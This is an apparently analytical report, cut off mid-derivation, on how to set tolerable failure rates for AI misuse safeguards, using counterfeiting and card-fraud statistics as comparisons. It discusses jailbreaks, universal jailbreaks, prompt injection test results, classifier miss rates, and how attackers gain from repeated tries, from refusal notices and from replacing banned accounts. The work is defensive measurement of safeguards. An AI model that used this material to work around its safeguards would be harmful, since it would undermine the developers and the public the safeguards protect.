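# Setting tolerable failure rates for AI safeguards: lessons from counterfeit money and card fraud

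## Why safeguards, banknotes and payment cards all have a failure rate

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops or discourages people from using an AI system to do harm. The companies that build the most capable AI models use several safeguards at once, and some harmful requests still get through. Similarly, some counterfeit notes end up in shop tills, and banks approve some payments that thieves make with other people's cards. Central banks and card networks have dealt with this for decades and have developed fairly settled ways of deciding how much counterfeiting and fraud to tolerate. AI developers, and the governments now starting to supervise them, face a comparable decision with only a few years' experience.

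### Safeguards on AI models

The safeguards discussed here concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Developers worry about uplift, the extra harm an attacker can do with an AI system than without one. When Anthropic, an American developer, launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described uplift as help towards serious harm that a malicious person could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that the maker of ChatGPT published with a new family of models, identifies one main biological and chemical concern as a novice who uses the model to make and release a known agent. For cyberattacks, OpenAI singles out a break-in to industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking.

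A developer could block these subjects altogether, but much of the same knowledge is useful to honest people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A company searching its own software for security holes also asks a model many of the same questions as an attacker would. Safeguards therefore have to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, and they make mistakes with both. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a safeguard lets through. A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard wrongly blocks, or a genuine payment or banknote that a bank or a machine wrongly rejects.

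The first safeguard against a harmful request is the model itself, which developers train to decline such requests. Attackers respond to this refusal training with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Refusal training has improved quickly but still lets some harmful requests through. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

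The next safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classes as harmful. OpenAI runs its classifiers in two tiers. A fast one checks only whether a conversation touches on a sensitive subject. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of prohibited kinds of help and blocks it if it matches. On test sets that OpenAI made deliberately hard, the two tiers together caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology material and 80.6 per cent of high-risk cyber material, so they missed about 5 and 19 per cent. Ordinary traffic contains few cases that difficult, so these figures are not estimates of the miss rates in everyday use. When Anthropic's classifiers fire on Fable 5, a less capable model answers the request instead. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per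 cent to 4.4 per cent.

Other safeguards work on the person behind the request. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that staff can search it for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, and the company can then restrict or ban it. Identity checks let a developer give a known laboratory or security team help that it withholds from strangers.

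Anthropic calls combining safeguards "defense in depth". For example, if a model refuses nine in ten harmful requests and a classifier catches nine in ten, only one in a hundred gets through, provided the two fail independently. But a clever prompt may well fool both for the same reason. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make that less likely.

AI developers do not expect their safeguards to stop every attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that making a model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from the more worrying universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra also says that some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind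 all current systems of this kind.

Companies have an interest in saying this, since it excuses their failures in advance, but outside testing mostly supports the claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers cannot. GPT-6 Astra did better in tests by four private firms, which found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches still found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the company then added protections against them.

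Developers can make jailbreaks expensive. Anthropic's stated aim is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can notice them before anybody uses them at scale. The cost of a jailbreak varies widely between models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models and broke two for under $300 each. It found no universal jailbreak for the other two below an estimated $14,000.

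### The life of a counterfeit note

A counterfeiter earns nothing from a forged banknote until somebody accepts it. The US National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) describes the steps. The counterfeiter prints the notes, perhaps stockpiles them, and then exchanges them for cash, goods or services, which is known as passing. A note may then circulate among several honest people before a cashier, a bank or a machine recognises it as counterfeit and withdraws it. Whoever is holding the note at that point loses its face value.

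How far a counterfeit note circulates depends on who made it. In the United States, amateurs with ink-jet printers make many of the fakes, and people usually spot these the first time they are spent or soon after. At the other extreme, state-sponsored printers make "supernotes" on the same kind of presses used for genuine notes. Supernotes would fool most cash handlers, although an experienced cash handler, rather than a machine, was the first to catch one, because the paper felt wrong.

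Police statistics separate passed counterfeits, which entered circulation before anyone found them, from seized counterfeits, which the authorities confiscated before they could cost a shopkeeper anything. In the fiscal year 2005 the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting of the dollar, recorded about $61 million in passed notes and $35 million in seized notes at home and abroad. Neither figure includes undetected fakes. The Secret Service estimated that the amount of counterfeit currency in circulation was up to five times what it recovered each year.

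That gap exists partly because a person who hands in a fake gets no compensation and may have to spend time answering questions. The National Research Council's committee supposed that many holders would therefore rather destroy the note or keep it as a souvenir. Makers of cash-counting machines told the committee that some retailers preferred not to buy the counterfeit-detection module, because they would then have to deal with the fakes their own cashiers had accepted. Paying people for forged notes would remove the disincentive, but it would also let counterfeiters exchange their fakes for genuine money.

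Central banks usually measure counterfeiting in parts per million (ppm), the number of counterfeit notes detected per million genuine notes in circulation. Some set a target for this figure. The euro's figure was 14 ppm in 2025, one of the lowest since the currency began, according to the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). The ECB and its partners withdrew about 444,000 counterfeits that year, which implies roughly 32 billion genuine notes in circulation. The ppm figure measures how rare detected counterfeits are among all notes. Unlike an AI safeguard's miss rate, it does not measure the fraction of attempts that succeed.

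### The life of a disputed card payment

Suppose a thief orders a television online with a stolen card number. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its bank, the acquirer. The acquirer forwards them over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that issued the card. The issuer has to approve or decline the purchase within seconds. It can check that the account is open and has enough money or credit, and compare the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending, but it cannot see who is placing the order. If it approves, the shop ships the television.

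The fraud is discovered later, typically when the real cardholder notices an unfamiliar charge and disputes it. The issuer refunds the cardholder and may then reclaim the money from the shop through the acquirer, a process called a chargeback. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence that the purchase was genuine. The network's rules determine whether the issuer or the shop bears the loss.

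In the United States, law and regulation limit what a cardholder can lose to a thief, so issuers and merchants bear most of the cost of card fraud, as Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2012) explain in *The efficiency and integrity of payment card systems*. Their figures are old but give a sense of scale. Fraud on debit and prepaid cards in 2009 cost about 9 cents for every $100 spent, of which issuers bore about 5 cents and merchants 4. The industry usually quotes fraud in basis points (hundredths of one per cent), so this is a rate of about 9 basis points. Credit card fraud losses in 2011 were around 5 basis points, roughly a tenth of what issuers wrote off because honest customers failed to pay their debts.

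Cheney and colleagues, mostly researchers at two US Federal Reserve Banks, write that eliminating fraud entirely is "neither possible nor efficient". Stronger protection costs money, and past some point the expense outweighs the harm it would prevent. They also count harm beyond the stolen money, because fraud takes up victims' time and can weaken the public confidence that a card network needs to be useful to anyone.

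Card issuers learn about many of their failures from customers, who report fraud to get their money back. People holding a forged note have reason to keep quiet, so central banks have to rely much more on checks at tills and sorting machines.

### How much failure to accept

What failure rate should a developer or regulator accept for safeguards on an AI model, and which parts of the payment industry's reasoning carry over? The first question has no standard answer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Anthropic has similarly complained that governments lack an agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Its complaint came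 after a reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline for most of June 2026.

The comparison between AI safeguards and banknotes or cards is this report's own, and the central bankers and payment researchers cited above were not writing about AI. Anthropic's own analogy is with software, which is never immune to security flaws. Payments are a better comparison in one respect, because the institutions responsible for them publish loss rates and openly discuss how much loss is worth preventing.

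The comparison calls for caution because AI misuse differs from counterfeiting and card fraud in three ways. An issuer can refund a fraudulent payment and a bank can pull a forged note out of circulation, but a developer cannot take back a dangerous answer, even if it bans the account that obtained it. Issuers and merchants also pay for much of the card fraud they fail to stop, which gives them a direct reason to weigh those losses against the cost of preventing them. By contrast, the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or engineered disease would mostly be strangers to the model's developer, and they might never learn that a model was involved. Finally, no single forged note or stolen card number can do damage on the scale of the worst cases in OpenAI's threat scenarios.

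Three ideas from payments are worth testing on AI. Detection probability is the chance that somebody notices an attempt, whether or not they stop it. Attacker cost is the money, time and skill an attacker needs to succeed, plus the risk of punishment. Acceptable loss is the level of harm at which further prevention costs more than it saves, or the level an authority has decided to tolerate.

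## What a failure rate counts

Before choosing a tolerable failure rate, a developer has to decide what to count. Suppose 50 people try to misuse a model in a year, and each sends it 200 harmful requests. The safeguards let through 10 of the 10,000 requests, a miss rate of 0.1 per cent. The 10 answers go to nine people, so 18 per cent of the attackers succeed at least once. The attackers try 2,000 different jailbreaks, of which four, or 0.2 per cent, work. One attacker uses an answer to hurt somebody, so there is one harmful outcome that year. The developer could give any of these numbers as the failure rate in a safety report.

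Published studies sometimes compare rates that count different things. Jailbreak studies usually report an "attack success rate", but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the term covers several incompatible calculations. One study it examines compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open model made by Meta, and reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. For the method that scored 89 per cent, the experimenters had generated 392 answers to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while for the other they had generated a single answer.

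Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2, 50 times each. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. Another study, which judged success with a different system, had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Much of the success credited to jailbreak methods may have come from repeated attempts.

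### Many tries at a small miss rate

Persistence pays because small chances accumulate. Let m be the miss rate and n the number of tries. Assume for now that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. A single try fails with probability 1 − m, and all n tries fail with probability (1 − m)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − m)^n

At a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

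| Miss rate per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

The values repeat along the diagonals because an attacker can cancel out a tenfold cut in the miss rate by making ten times as many attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Models refuse some harmful requests almost every time and let others through fairly often, so an attacker who needs one particular answer may gain little by asking again. Tests of Claude Opus 5 that Anthropic reported in July 2026 departed widely from the formula. They measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a file or web page that an AI system will read while working for someone else. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56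 per cent of all attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about 27 scenarios should have been broken, but only 13 were. In a similar test, the model operated a computer through its screen, and 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded. The formula predicts that nine of the 14 scenarios would be broken, but every success came from a single scenario, where roughly 15 of the 200 attempts worked.

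*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives the same pattern from a mathematical model. When some requests are more likely to succeed than others, the share of requests that still fail after repeated tries shrinks much more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

Variation has the opposite effect when the attacker does not care which request succeeds. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own chance of success, p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance that at least one of n requests works is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A single request that works half the time raises this chance more than 500 requests that each work one time in a thousand. An average miss rate is a poor guide to such weak spots, so Jones and colleagues also calculate the highest chance for any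 one request and the share of requests whose chance exceeds a chosen threshold.

Attackers also learn as they go. A refusal can show them which words to change, and someone who finds a working prompt will use it again or pass it on. A universal jailbreak links the outcomes of thousands of requests. In these cases the chance of success rises from one try to the next instead of staying at m. Bans lower an attacker's overall chance of success, since one who loses an account after ten tries may never make the other 990.

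### What parts per million leaves out

Central banks' ppm figures are easy to misread. The ECB presents its 14 ppm for 2025 as a sign that people are unlikely to receive a counterfeit. That is probably true, but 14 in a million is not the chance of receiving one, because the million includes notes that sit in safes and drawers for years.

*PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting*, a 2025 article in the trade newsletter Currency News, criticises the denominator of the counterfeiting rate, which includes every genuine note in circulation. Research by the Bank of England, the ECB and the Reserve Bank of Australia suggests that people use only about a fifth of banknotes for payments. Savers at home and abroad hold most of the rest. Counterfeits, however, are concentrated among the notes that change hands. In 2023 the authorities removed 116,000 counterfeit Bank of England notes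 from circulation, against more than 4.6 billion genuine ones, or 25 parts per million (ppm). If only a fifth of the genuine notes were used for payments, the rate measured against those notes would be about 125 ppm.

Currency News proposes making this second calculation the standard measure, and estimating the number of notes people use for payments from cash machine withdrawals. This would be an improvement, mainly because a rush to hoard cash would no longer make counterfeiting appear to fall. It still would not give the chance of receiving a fake in a particular payment, because a note can change hands many times in a year.

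The numerator of the ppm figure also excludes seized counterfeits, which in some years outnumber the passed ones. In 2019 the authorities took 453,000 counterfeit Bank of England notes out of circulation and seized another 536,000, after police broke up a gang that printed good copies of the £20 note. The ppm figure therefore left out more than half of the counterfeits known to the authorities that year. In *Counterfeit Corner*, counterfeit specialist Kerre Corbin adds that the count may miss notes held by the police, and that these can differ greatly in quality from the ones that turn up at banks.

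Excluding seizures makes sense when measuring harm to the public, but it can make ppm a badly misleading measure of how many fakes criminals produce. A developer must make the same choice about requests that its classifiers block, which belong in a count of attempted misuse but not in a count of harmful answers.

### Estimating the fakes nobody finds

Undetected counterfeits are missing from every official count. In *Counterfeiting*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Chant (2004) tried to estimate how many there were. In 2001 the bank, businesses and the public detected about 129,000 counterfeit notes in use in Canada. The number circulating at any one time can't be estimated from that count alone, because it also depends on how long fakes last before somebody spots them. If they lasted a day on average, about 350 would have been in circulation. If they lasted a month, there would have been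 10,750, and if they lasted five years, 645,000.

Chant first calculated a floor and a ceiling for the number of counterfeit notes in circulation. The Bank of Canada regularly sorts used notes and removes the fakes. For the floor, Chant applied the proportion of fakes it finds to all the notes in the country, which gives 75,138. This is too low because shops and commercial banks remove some fakes before the notes reach the central bank. For the ceiling, Chant multiplied the floor by the ratio of all detected fakes to those the central bank detected, which gives 528,518. This would be right only if the central bank sorted every note as often as people spent it, which it did not.

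To narrow the range, Chant estimated how long a fake survives, using the 1998 arrest of a gang that had been producing high-quality counterfeit $100 notes. After the arrest, detections of that series fell by about 8 per cent a month, which implied an average life of roughly a year. Chant extended the result to other denominations by comparing how quickly genuine notes wear out. The final estimate was about 84,000 fakes in circulation, or two-thirds of the number detected during the year. It also implied that the public caught only about 6 to 13 per cent of fakes each time notes changed hands.

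The estimate depends on victims reporting the fakes they found and on one series of unusually good forgeries, which probably lasted longer than most. Even so, it shows how much the choice of measure matters. Three different figures for Canada in 2001 can all be given in "parts per million". People and machines detected 129 fakes during the year for every million genuine notes, and Chant estimated that about 84 per million were circulating at any one time. The Bank of Canada found 49 fakes in every million notes it sorted.

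These figures can also change when the amount of counterfeiting does not. The Bank of Canada began sorting notes less often in 1997, which gave fakes more time to build up between checks and raised the proportion it found. Similarly, a developer's reported account bans per million users could fall because fewer people were attempting misuse, because the developer had become worse at detecting it, or because many harmless users had joined.

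AI also has no obvious equivalent of the arrested gang. Chant could watch one batch of forgeries disappear from circulation, but a harmful answer leaves the developer's system and may never come to anyone's attention again.

### Card fraud as a share of payments

Card fraud statistics are easier to interpret because the numerator and denominator are both payments made in the same period. According to the European Banking Authority and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, fraud made up 0.033 per cent (3.3 basis points) of the value of payments on European cards in 2024. By number of payments, the rate was about 0.015 per cent, so the average fraudulent payment was more than twice as large as the average payment. The rate by number is better for judging how often fraud happens, and the rate by value for judging how much money is involved.

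Even these rates do not measure how well the safeguards work. The US Federal Reserve's figures count only fraudulent payments that went through, not those that a bank declined (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*). If half as many thieves attempted fraud next year, the fraud rate would fall by half even if the banks' defences stayed the same. A safeguard's miss rate is the number of successful frauds divided by the number of all attempts, including those that failed.

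A low rate can also go with a large loss. Credit transfers move money directly between bank accounts, and only about 0.001 per cent of their value in Europe in 2024 was fraudulent. That came to €2.5 billion, almost twice the €1.3 billion of card fraud, because people and companies move so much money this way. Averages also hide differences within a category. The EBA and ECB found that card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments.

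An AI developer could publish the number of harmful answers per million conversations, the closest equivalent of a card fraud rate, but this would be a weak basis for a safety limit. The rate would fall whenever more people asked for harmless things like recipes, even if the number of harmful answers stayed the same. Harmful answers also have no natural equivalent of payment value, which would give a dangerous answer more weight than a trivial one.

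### What a clean test can establish

Developers cannot observe most misuse directly, so they estimate miss rates by attacking their own safeguards. Often the safeguards stop every attack, which sets an upper limit on the miss rate but does not show that it is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when m is approximately 3/n. A higher miss rate would have produced at least one miss in more than 95 per cent of such test runs.

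The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 cases (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

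For an AI safeguard, the limit can be uncomfortably high. Anthropic ran a private bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, before it released Claude Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreak. If each submission was an independent test, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is 0.15 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this attacker's chance is below 1 per cent, a developer would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure.

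Jones and colleagues suggest a way to learn more from a small test. They estimate each request's chance of success, even when it is tiny, rather than recording only whether the request succeeded. They then extrapolate from the requests most likely to succeed to the worst one in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for spotting problems early, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety limit. The method also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

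The 3/n bound is weaker still when the tests are not independent. In another of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 web-browsing scenarios, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards switched on. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.23 per cent. If the ten attempts in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 129 tests, and the limit is 2.3 per cent.

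Even the more cautious figure is too optimistic when attackers adapt. The bound holds only if future attacks resemble the tests, as a surgeon's next patients resemble the last ones, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one.

The public bug bounty on Fable 5 shows how much a failure rate depends on the unit used. According to SC Media, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. The 3/n rule would put the chance of finding a universal jailbreak below 0.003 per cent per attempt. But the attempts took only about 1,000 hours, so the same rule applied to time gives an upper limit of three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one for every 330 hours of similar effort. A small team could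 do that much work in a few weeks. Once the team had found a universal jailbreak, the miss rate measured on other people's failed attempts would no longer apply to that team.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The count of failures also depends on who judges them. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the others contained only general information available elsewhere. Those general answers might still count as jailbreaks if the term means any answer the model should have refused, but not if it means real uplift.

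Automated judges also introduce errors. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models both give harmful answers half the time and a judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it puts the rate of harmful answers at 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. They also found supposedly harmful test questions that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering such a question should not count as a failure against a safety limit.

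### Stating a tolerable rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend making success rates comparable by specifying what counts as a success, which harmful requests are in scope, and what resources and information the attacker has. A tolerable failure rate needs all of this and a time limit. It is most useful when stated per attacker, as the chance that a person with a given level of skill and access, making up to a given number of tries, gets at least one seriously harmful answer within a given period.

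For example, a developer might accept a 1 per cent chance that a novice gets usable help with any item on an agreed list of biological threats within a year, using an ordinary account and up to 1,000 tries. If the tries were independent, the safeguard could miss only about 0.001 per cent of these tries. The rate is measured over novices who make a serious attempt, so adding a million harmless users does not lower it.

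The developer would also have to estimate how many such people there are. If 200 novices tried in a year and each had a 1 per cent chance of success, two would succeed on average, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87 per cent.

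## Detection probability: stopping an attempt and catching the person

That calculation assumes a fixed 200 novices. But how many people attempt misuse, and how long they persist, depends partly on what happens to those who are detected. A bank that declines a thief's payment for a television prevents that loss, but the thief can try another stolen card number at another shop a minute later. Arresting the thief prevents those later attempts and may deter other thieves.

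A safeguard can be good at blocking attempts while catching almost none of the people behind them. This matters most when attempts are easy to repeat, as they are with AI models.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the account of deterrence that economists still start from. People commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time. Let Y be the offender's gain, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment, expressed as a sum of money. If U(x) is the value the offender places on an amount x, the expected value of offending is:

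p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For an offender who is neutral about risk, the expected gain from a crime is Y − pf, where Y is the proceeds, p is the chance of conviction and f is the punishment expressed in money. If a fraud brings in $1,000, the chance of conviction is 10 per cent and the punishment is as bad as losing $5,000, the fraud is worth $500 on average. Doubling either the chance of conviction or the punishment would reduce that to zero.

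Harsher punishment seems cheaper than catching more people, which takes more police and judges. Becker showed that if offenders were neutral about risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely severely. But he noted that people with experience of the courts tended to think offenders cared more about the chance of conviction than about the severity of punishment. In his model, that would mean offenders like taking risks.

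The evidence mostly supports the people with court experience. Nagin's review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending among Floridians at 18, when they move to adult courts and face harsher punishments. Helland and Tabarrok did find an effect from California's "three strikes" law. People with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one. But the study also calculated that the costs of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefits of preventing those crimes. Offenders also tend to know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*.

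Extra policing has a better record of deterring crime. Sherman and Weisburd doubled patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots, and calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin attributes most of policing's deterrent effect to officers acting as "sentinels", whose presence persuades people not to offend. There is less evidence that arresting offenders deters others.

I am wary of applying the results on street policing directly to AI. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud changed less, presumably because fraudsters, like people who misuse AI models, don't work in view of the police.

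Another of Nagin's examples applies better to AI safeguards. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail gave people who owed court fines a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin argues that a certain consequence deters only if it is unpleasant, though it need not be harsh. A ban that a user can get round in two minutes would not be unpleasant enough, however reliably a developer imposed it.

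### Who catches a counterfeit

A forged note can be found in a shop, at a commercial bank, by the central bank's sorting machines or in a police raid. *The Social Costs of Currency Counterfeiting* (2015), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, gives a breakdown of the counterfeits that people and machines detected in Australia in 2013.

| Who detected the counterfeit | Share |
| --- | --- |
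| General public | about 10% |
| Businesses | about 34% |
| Reserve Bank, commercial banks and cash-handling companies | about 32% |
| Not specified | about 24% |

The last row is there largely because people were unfamiliar with the paper form that must accompany a counterfeit sent to the federal police.

Detecting a fake note later reveals less about the counterfeiter. A cashier who spots one at the till can see who presented it, though that customer may not have known it was fake. A bank that finds one in a supermarket's weekly takings has hundreds of possible customers to consider, and a central bank that finds one with a sorting machine cannot link it to any customer. These later checks protect the next holder but do little to deter the counterfeiter. A police raid is the exception, since it can catch the counterfeiter along with the stock.

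Chant estimated that the public in Canada detected roughly 6 to 13 per cent of fakes each time notes changed hands. If the rate is 10 per cent and also applies to a counterfeiter's own purchases, someone who passes 20 notes one at a time has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one detected. But a cashier who notices a fake may simply hand it back, which stops the purchase without catching the counterfeiter.

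Counterfeiters can also choose where to spend. Supermarkets, grocers, restaurants and cafes received almost half of the fakes that Australian businesses took in. The Reserve Bank paper suggests this is because these places handle many small cash payments in quick succession, which leaves little time to look at each note.

### Why card issuers learn about fraud late

Card issuers have far better records than shopkeepers, but they still need time to discover a fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports delays from a real detection system. Only 1 per cent of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, and 30 per cent within a day. Blocking most of the rest took up to a week or ten days.

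Delay also affects the models that score payments, because they learn from labels, the records of which past payments turned out to be fraudulent. Dhama (2026), in *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks*, describes four problems with these labels from inside Mastercard:

- They arrive late, often weeks after the payment.
- Some never arrive, because the issuer does not think a formal report is worth the trouble.
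- Some are wrong, for example when cardholders dispute purchases they really made.
- Declined payments never get one, since nobody finds out whether they would have been fraudulent.

Dhama proves a lower bound on how far any detection system must fall short of the best policy in hindsight. Other things equal, the bound is proportional to:

1 / √((1 − γ)(1 − δ)(1 − ε)²)

Here γ is the share of labels that issuers never report, δ is the share of payments they decline, and ε is the sum of the two error rates in the labels (fraud marked as honest, and honest payments marked as fraud). If half the labels go unreported, the floor is about 41 per cent higher than with full reporting, and a better model cannot remove the difference. Dhama concludes that improving reporting may often be a better investment than improving models. The result is a worst-case theorem that Dhama does not test on real payments,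 so I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

Some kinds of fraud leave even less to learn from. In *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (2026), Dhama considers a criminal ring that gets a credit card in an invented person's name. For six months the ring makes small purchases and pays every bill, so the issuer raises the limit from $2,000 to $15,000. The ring then spends the whole limit in 72 hours and disappears, which fraud specialists call a bust-out. According to Dhama's proof, no classifier that looks at one account at a time can do better than guessing during those six months. An issuer has to look for links between accounts, and larger rings are easier to find.

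Dhama reaches a similar result for scams in which victims send the money themselves. A romance scam victim pays from their own phone, at home, at a normal hour. If such payments have the same features as honest ones, no classifier that sees only the payment can tell them apart. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and real scam payments probably differ somewhat from ordinary ones. Still, the proof shows that an investigator would have to look at the messages that came before the payment.

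### Catching people who misuse AI

AI developers have most of these problems too, but they lack the card industry's best source of information. Cardholders dispute charges because they want a refund, and nobody does the equivalent for harmful answers. When a classifier blocks a request, the developer, like a bank that has declined a payment, usually never learns whether the person meant harm. The romance scam also has a counterpart, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can send exactly the same question.

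Blocking can also help the attacker. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Honest users had good reason to want these notices, but the notices also give an attacker a quick way to test which wordings get through.

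Reviewing logs afterwards gives the developer a second chance to notice an attack, provided the logs still exist. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that keeping them for 30 days has real downsides with customers. According to Dhama, card disputes typically take 30 to 120 days to label a transaction as fraudulent or legitimate. If AI misuse came to light that slowly, some of the relevant conversations might already have been deleted.

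The usual penalty is a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. The number of banned accounts is a poor guide to how many people were attempting serious harm, because it covers every kind of violation and one person can have many accounts.

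Commercial copying is the clearest example of this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, to train their own models on the answers. They bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

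Many of the individual prompts looked harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods or sent near-identical prompts with coordinated timing. Dhama proposes the same remedy for bust-outs. It works well against an operation with thousands of accounts, but a lone novice with five accounts leaves a much weaker pattern.

Evidence from outside the model can also help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and ended with a ban on a cluster of accounts.

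### When a ban is the only consequence

Developers can refer cases to the police, which can lead to penalties that developers cannot impose. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026). The figure also depends on OpenAI's threshold for referring a case.

The threshold for telling the police matters. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but they saw no credible and imminent plan and did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that about eight months later the same person killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

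O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that under its revised rules the company would now refer the account. The letter also disclosed that the perpetrator had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it learned of this account only after the perpetrator's name became public. OpenAI had detected the first account, but the ban did not keep the person off ChatGPT. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

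### The race between success and a ban

A simple model shows how much a ban is worth. Suppose that each try succeeds with chance s, gets the account banned with chance d, and otherwise has no effect. The attacker can succeed on the first try, or on the second if nothing happened on the first, and so on. The chance of success before a ban is:

s + (1 − s − d)s + (1 − s − d)²s + … = s/(s + d)

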